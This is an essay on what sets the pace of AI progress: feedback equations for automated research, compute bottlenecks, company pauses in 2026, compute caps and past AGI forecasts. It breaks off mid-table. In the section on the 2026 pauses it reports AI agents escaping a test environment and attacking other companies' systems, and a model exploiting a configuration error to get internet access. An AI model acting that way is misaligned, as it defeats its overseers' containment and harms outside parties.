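The standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, has the same form as the equation for better methods in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of a compute slowdown. Research effort, R, takes the place of experimental compute:

**growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β**

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly further gains get harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The constant k sets the starting pace.

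With human researchers, R grows only if someone hires more of them. With AI researchers, better methods increase R by themselves. If methods become twice as efficient, and this also halves the cost of running a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and with fixed hardware the equation becomes:

**growth rate of A = k′ × A^(λ − β)**

Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input.

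Suppose AI does all the research, efficiency now doubles every eight months, and λ is 1. If β is 1.5, r is about 0.67. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the next gains 2.8 times as hard to find, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. The first four doublings take 8, 11, 16 and 23 months. After twenty years, methods are about 180 times as efficient, and the next doubling will take almost nine years.

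If β is two thirds instead, r is 1.5. Each doubling makes the next gains only 1.6 times as hard to find, so with twice as many AI researchers the next doubling takes about 20% less time. The first four doublings take 8, 6.3, 5 and 4 months. Methods are 64 times as efficient after 29 months, and after 39 months the equation gives an infinite value.

Nobody expects infinite growth, so the equation must fail at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to the "generation time", which is the time it takes to build a better system and put it to work on the next one. Growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

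Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.5, efficiency's doubling time would fall below three months after a little over two years. Developers can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but some delay would remain. Ord also notes that mathematical models of this kind usually assume that AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not smarter, so these models may understate what is possible.

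The value of r is uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The time also depends on the starting pace. In the example with r at 1.5, a tenfold speed-up takes almost three years, but only 16 months if efficiency is already growing tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess.

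The slowdown forecast used an estimated r of 0.95 for OpenAI, just below the threshold. At that value progress would barely slow, because each doubling would take only about 4% longer than the last. The available estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and small errors in r make a large difference to the result.

A high r also does little to accelerate progress unless the technology does its own research. In the chip industry, r was about 5 and better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but people still did most of the work, so progress remained steady.

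### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a company suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them may end up waiting to run experiments.

How serious this problem would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. The usual formula, with equal weights for both inputs, is:

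**F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

F is effective research effort, K is compute for research and L is the number of researchers, each set to 1 at the start. The table shows how F changes when compute stays the same.

| σ | F with 1,000 times as many researchers | F with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 | no limit |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.89 | 16 | about 300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
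| 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. In their baseline model, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

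In the second version, researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest frontier model. The cost of these experiments has risen faster than wages because frontier models have grown so much. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier-sized experiments.

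The two estimates disagree, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, crossing from substitutes to complements. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

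Other evidence is mixed too. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so small experiments would have underestimated it, which supports the second version. But researchers can often predict from a series of small tests how a method will perform at scale, and Patel and Han found large gains from better data in small models. AI systems might also get better at making such predictions. The most plausible case is that experiments have to grow with frontier models, but more slowly.

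Whether money, technical factors and science policy will set the pace depends heavily on the answer. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion on fixed hardware would require discoveries to make later ones so much easier to find that human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves. They consider this implausible. Without an explosion, AI systems doing research would speed up progress temporarily, after which it would again depend on how fast companies could add compute. The claim would still hold, though science policy would play a smaller part. If σ is well above 1, AI's own research could set the pace.

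AI could also help pay for the compute it needs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Because AI's own success generates the money in this simulation, the resulting growth starts with AI rather than with investors.

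### What if AI can do only part of the research?

Even with plenty of compute, research can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. If people still have to do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can speed up at most tenfold. If they have to do 1%, the limit is a hundredfold.

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. More efficient AI does more research per unit of compute, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of the same AI does not reduce that share.

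Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one 100 times cheaper but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

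AI progress might also accelerate in some fields and not in others. AI R&D is done on computers, and many of its experiments have clear results, so AI systems can quickly test a change and keep it if it works. Biology depends on slower and more expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for skills such as programming and mathematics than for AI's abilities in general. Benchmark scores for those skills could then rise very quickly with much less effect on most of the economy.

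### How much AI research did AI do in 2026?

The best-known measure is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work by itself with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude's 26% took no human time and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, research would be about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work it leads is mostly the easier work.

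According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's Pachocki had predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, reports OpenAI's claim that its systems routinely complete such tasks.

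OpenAI's figures for everyday work are less impressive. In October, its agents still failed more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks. This doesn't rule out success on some longer tasks, but staff clearly have to check the results. The success rate on the two- to four-hour tasks had doubled since March, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's conclusion in September that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

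AI systems have also improved at choosing what to do next, which researchers often consider the hardest part of their work to automate. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

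Companies now use much more compute for this work. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds the models very useful, though it doesn't show how much they speed up research.

The evidence on speed is less clear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration. After METR's investigation in October, Davidson concluded that extra labour from AI had roughly doubled the speed of the company's research.

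Both could be right, because faster research improves methods but doesn't directly add chips. If research becomes twice as fast, efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute grows 45-fold instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that speeds up overall progress by only about 40%. To double the overall pace without more chips, methods would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

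### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so that 15% more research effort would eventually produce about 15% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

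They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, the staff would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

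The inputs to this calculation are very rough. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. If efficiency grows only twofold, the threshold rises to about 24%. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and a broader METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point, below even the 7% threshold. Doubling people's productivity also less than doubles research output, because people do only part of the work.

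The most likely answer is therefore "not yet", but that may soon change. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each additional point seems to be growing, since early coding models helped researchers little and recent ones help them a lot. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that AI R&D will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

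Full automation would not guarantee a large acceleration. In 2025 METR asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely it was that effective compute would grow at three times its former pace for two years before 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' answer rose only to 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

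These low numbers make more sense given how much faster research would have to become. If the supply of chips kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve about six times as fast to triple the pace of overall progress. The survey was very small, and it took place before most of the advances in automated research, so answers might well be higher today.

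## Can governments and companies change the pace on purpose?

In 2026 the companies that build frontier models began to hold back some of their own work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry must go further and improve its models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

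*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. The length of that delay is the best measure of how much restraint matters. When a company stops a training run it could afford, the delay isn't caused by a shortage of money, chips or ideas, so it counts against the claim that these set the pace. Governments can also try to speed AI up, but public research funding often takes years to have an effect.

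### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI was the first to pause, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked other companies' systems. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, about six weeks after the incident.

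OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not want to stop for long. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" and of preparing for similar development outside the company.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems, then fixed the flaws they found. Outside evaluators later found several more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without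 Internet After Cyber Incidents*, so further interruptions are quite possible.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new version. Holding back a release doesn't by itself slow research, since a company can keep training the next model.

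Anthropic's delay is longer and did not follow an incident. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if safety work isn't far enough along. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Its staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks, because the company can use its chips to run experiments or improve existing models in the meantime.

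*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Why they have not stopped for longer

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety rules. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Leads are only a few months, so a long pause would probably erase the lead that the policy requires.

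In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a complete stop, calling it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders can't rely on that, since the company would be judging its own work while under pressure to compete.

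He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a serious flaw in Anthropic's strategy of leading in order to set a good example, because its rivals then race too. If he is right, a pause by the leading company might also slow its rivals a little. Scientific American reports that some sceptics think the talk of danger is itself a business strategy. The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of that suspicion, since they involved real sacrifices, but a company that wants to win could still pause briefly.

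### Have export controls slowed China?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' compute, because China cannot yet make comparable chips in large numbers. The US government has since allowed some sales again, and Chinese companies also smuggle in chips and rent computing power abroad.

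ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main estimates of the effect. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which the think tank IFP calculates should put them about 13 months ahead. This is consistent with past growth in effective compute. If it grows 15-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth just over 12 months.

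Epoch AI has measured a shorter lag, finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add about two months to that figure, because American companies often keep their best models private before release.

Copying probably explains most of the difference. Chinese laboratories train their models on the output of American ones, and IFP estimates that this recovers about 6.5 months of the lag. They can also wait a few months after American companies buy training data and then buy it for much less, and they can adopt methods that others have already tested. So even if the controls explained the whole compute gap, they would have held Chinese AI back by about 13 months in theory and roughly half that in practice.

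The lag could grow if American companies get better at preventing copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and customers can always see which actions a coding agent takes.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models from any country were about three months behind the frontier. Once such a model is public, nobody can recall it. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous ability therefore probably delays its general use by months rather than years.

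Export controls affect who has the chips more than they affect the pace of AI as a whole. While memory and advanced factories are scarce, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, most likely an American one. The controls may have slightly sped up progress at the frontier. They also give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry, which could make the controls ineffective well before 2046.

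### What existing laws and agreements do

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But the company could still develop the model and sell it elsewhere, so the law is more likely to delay a model's release in Europe than its development.

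American state laws are weaker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned every six or seven minutes in October. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law limits how fast companies may improve their models.

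In September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. These steps have probably had almost no effect on the pace of AI progress so far. They could matter later, because any agreement to slow AI would need trusted auditors and regular contact with the Chinese government.

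Regulation can also speed up progress. OpenAI says its own safety requirements slow its releases, and legal requirements of the same kind presumably would too. But the incidents of 2026 stopped training for longer than a routine check would have, so rules that prevent accidents could save a company time overall. Rules can also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Freedom Bunker quotes this objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks only companies with large legal departments could cope with Amodei's proposals.

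### Capping the compute used for research

A more direct way to slow progress is to limit the share of compute that an AI company may use to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts. The limit would cover training, experiments, data preparation and the AI agents that help with this work. The company could use the rest of its chips to serve customers or do safety research.

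To show that it was complying, the company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs, and any job that made models more capable would count towards the limit, even if it also made them safer. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean give this example, in rounded figures:

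| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking control, so governments should use it to agree on something more lasting.

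Whether a year is realistic depends on how fast compute is growing and how much the development of better methods depends on compute. In the example, capabilities work uses 66% of compute before the change, counting the customer data that feeds into training. A 15% cap would cut that by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, capabilities work will have as much compute as before the cap after about 19 months.

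If methods improve only through compute, as in the main version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, the cap would eventually delay progress by about 19 months. If methods kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute, the delay would be about nine months. The estimate of one year falls between these, so it is plausible if all the leading companies obey the cap, but it would be too high if rivals not bound by the cap were close behind.

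The cap would delay progress once but wouldn't permanently lower its rate of growth. Because it limits a share of a company's compute, the company could double its allowance by doubling its total compute. In the example, the company would also have 2.7 times as much compute for its customers, whose payments could help it buy more chips. To slow AI over two decades, governments would have to keep tightening the cap or limit total compute.

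### Would a cap hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. A 15% cap would shrink the American advantage in research compute from 16-fold to about 3.6-fold. But each step in AI capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so the resulting lead would fall only from 13 months to about six. If China still closed half of that lead by copying, the actual lead would be about three months.

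AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American laboratories would also leave less for China and others to imitate or steal. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. That seems reasonable for a delay of a year, but three months is a thin margin, and it could disappear if Chinese companies got more chips.

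Delaying only the release of models would put the American lead over China at less risk. If American companies released each model six months later, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk notes that this wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the American companies, so it isn't really a way of pacing AI progress.

### Could companies cheat?

In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could use undeclared chips or label capabilities work as safety research. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. If a company hid capabilities work equal to 6% of its compute, it would be spending 21% of its compute on capabilities instead of 15%, and about three-quarters of the intended delay would remain.

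Lifland argues that almost any other way of slowing AI needs the same records. A company that had agreed not to use its newest model for research could break the agreement on chips that nobody was monitoring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested that companies publish a different measure, their models' perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity would be simpler to report, but it would miss improvements from later training, such as better reasoning.

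### When should a slowdown start?

IFP would have governments wait for evidence that automated research had passed a threshold of serious risk, then encourage companies to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but someone has to notice in time that the threshold has been passed, and companies can keep much of the evidence secret, as Anthropic did after METR's investigation.

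felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that a limit on research compute, adjusted as AI improves, would buy more useful time than a pause. The useful time is the time when AI has dangerous abilities that people are still learning to handle. An early pause uses up its months before then, and chip factories keep working in the meantime, so companies can catch up quickly afterwards.

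Amodei proposes another kind of limit, a waiting period before a new model may help to develop the next one. Anthropic has started with 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so AI progress could not accelerate without limit.

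Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model could continue doing research during each wait.

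### Would governments impose a limit?

The American public seems willing to slow AI development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. But the president does not want binding limits and can veto any law. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so they would need many Republican votes. Wiblin thinks Congress could still pass narrower measures with wide support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones.

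A limit that lasted for years would probably need China's agreement too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Limiting training runs alone would not be enough, because if training compute stopped growing but algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow at about 40% of its old pace on a logarithmic scale.

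The coalition would verify the limits by tracking chips and checking how their owners used them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that countries could start soon with physical inspections, in which foreign inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras. Most of the more technical methods need years of development. One promising idea is to limit the data that can flow between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together. Verification would get harder over time, as better training methods let developers do more with fewer chips spread over more places. Political will is therefore the main obstacle at first, but technical problems could become the main obstacle later.

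### How much time has restraint cost so far?

Restraint has delayed individual companies by weeks, and the field as a whole probably by less. OpenAI's two stops lasted 25 days in total, and its largest run was on hold for about six weeks. These delays can't simply be added to Anthropic's six weeks, because the frontier keeps advancing as long as one leading company does. Anthropic finished three training runs between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI stopped twice in those same months.

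Meanwhile, other causes sped up progress by much more. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate implies nearly 11 months of extra progress in a year. Even a complete six-week stop, counted at the new pace, would cancel only about a quarter of that gain.

A one-year delay, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, would be much longer than any company has accepted so far, but short compared with the twenty years to 2046. Restraint could affect the pace as much as money or chips over that period only if governments kept the growth of AI research below what companies could afford, year after year.

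## How well did earlier forecasts do, and which drivers did they misjudge?

A government that wants to delay powerful AI by a year needs some idea of when it would otherwise arrive. Researchers have been forecasting such dates since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The forecasts should be judged on their account of what drives progress as well as on their dates, because a forecaster can understand the drivers and still get the date wrong, or get it right by luck.

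### The optimists of 1956 to 1973

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years later. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

Simon's 1960 forecast is one of the most quoted in the history of AI, but Muehlhauser, who read it in context, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work and face-to-face services. His date was badly wrong, but his list looks right so far, since robots still fail at most household tasks.

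In 1959 I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which means some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, plus or minus ten years, so his central estimate had gone from 20 years away to 24.

Good's reasoning was better than his dates. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Once that was done, a machine like a human baby could be built for many times the cost, and people could teach it, which resembles the modern idea of scaling. But in 1962 he put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. In today's money, $500 million is roughly $5 billion, far less than OpenAI alone spent in 2025.

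Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

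Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In 1973 Donald Michie published a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Unless the first version of ChatGPT counts as an adult human intelligence, no computer had reached that level when the 50 years ended in 2022. More than half of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, but the largest group, who expected it to take over 50 years, has been right so far.

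The optimists mainly misjudged how hard it would be to find good methods. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, many early researchers believed that the principles behind great chess also underlay all intelligence. Others expected to learn how people think within a few years. The funding cuts of the 1970s can't explain these failures, because Simon's chess deadline passed in 1967. By the mid-1970s, most researchers had seen that methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones, and few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

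### Forecasts from the speed of the brain

Some later forecasters based their predictions on hardware instead. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many calculations a human brain does per second and when computers would reach that rate. He used this in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s.

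Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second, and the fastest supercomputer reached a hundred times that speed in 2008. But nobody had a program that could use that speed to produce intelligence. A machine also has to learn, and training a large neural network takes far more computation than running it for a few seconds.

### What 21 experts expected from money

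In March 2009, researchers met in Washington for AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as a person in every area. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 participants when AI would reach several milestones, and how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010).

One forecast milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the median participant gave a 10% chance of this by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73% of the time. The survey's organisers had encouraged participants to think of a harder, one-hour test, so this result doesn't settle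 whether the milestone has been reached. Still, progress looks faster than the median forecast.

A hypothetical $100 billion in funding moved participants' forecast dates for AGI by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, which money wouldn't produce. Several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. Some even expected massive funding to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. As Goertzel and colleagues point out, these participants had the most to gain from larger budgets, so they were probably sincere.

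A typing error makes the result harder to interpret. AI Impacts reports that the question sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Anyone who read the smaller figure had good reason to expect a smaller effect. But the comments about corruption and crash programmes suggest that several participants had an enormous sum in mind.

AI has since received far more than the imaginary $100 billion, and progress has been very fast. That doesn't necessarily refute the experts, because they were asked about money arriving in 2009. If the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by 40% a year since then, $100 billion in 2009 would have bought as much as about $330 million buys now, which is roughly the cost of one large training run.

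Most of the money would also have gone to the wrong methods, because the Transformer was still eight years away and a strong majority of participants favoured designs that combined many different approaches. They were therefore probably right about the effect of money on the AI of 2009, but they didn't foresee a method whose performance could keep improving with almost unlimited spending.

These participants were optimistic by the standards of their profession. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, 41% thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought computers never would.

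### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy was the leading AI forecast of the early 2020s. She tried to predict when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, she used the brain as a guide, but she estimated the computation needed to train a machine rather than to run it.

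The model has three main parts, as Tom Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. They are the compute needed with the methods of 2020, the rate at which better methods reduce that amount, and the compute that developers can buy. In simplified form, it works like this:

**years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)**

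Cotra estimated the compute needed by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, or anchors. The largest was all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. Others assumed a network about as powerful as a human brain and varied the length of the tasks it had to learn, from seconds to years. She also allowed for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough. The model gave a date in the early 2050s, and Cotra's own median was 2050.

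In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares the model with later data. The strange anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Cotra was right that scaling would drive progress, and fairly close on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated threefold growth.

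Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implied 1.7-fold growth, and lowered her figure because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a broad ability that nobody could yet test. But matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and later work on image classification found much faster gains on harder targets. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

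According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The distance from GPT-3 to a typical anchor was about twelve powers of ten, so the simplified formula gives these dates:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
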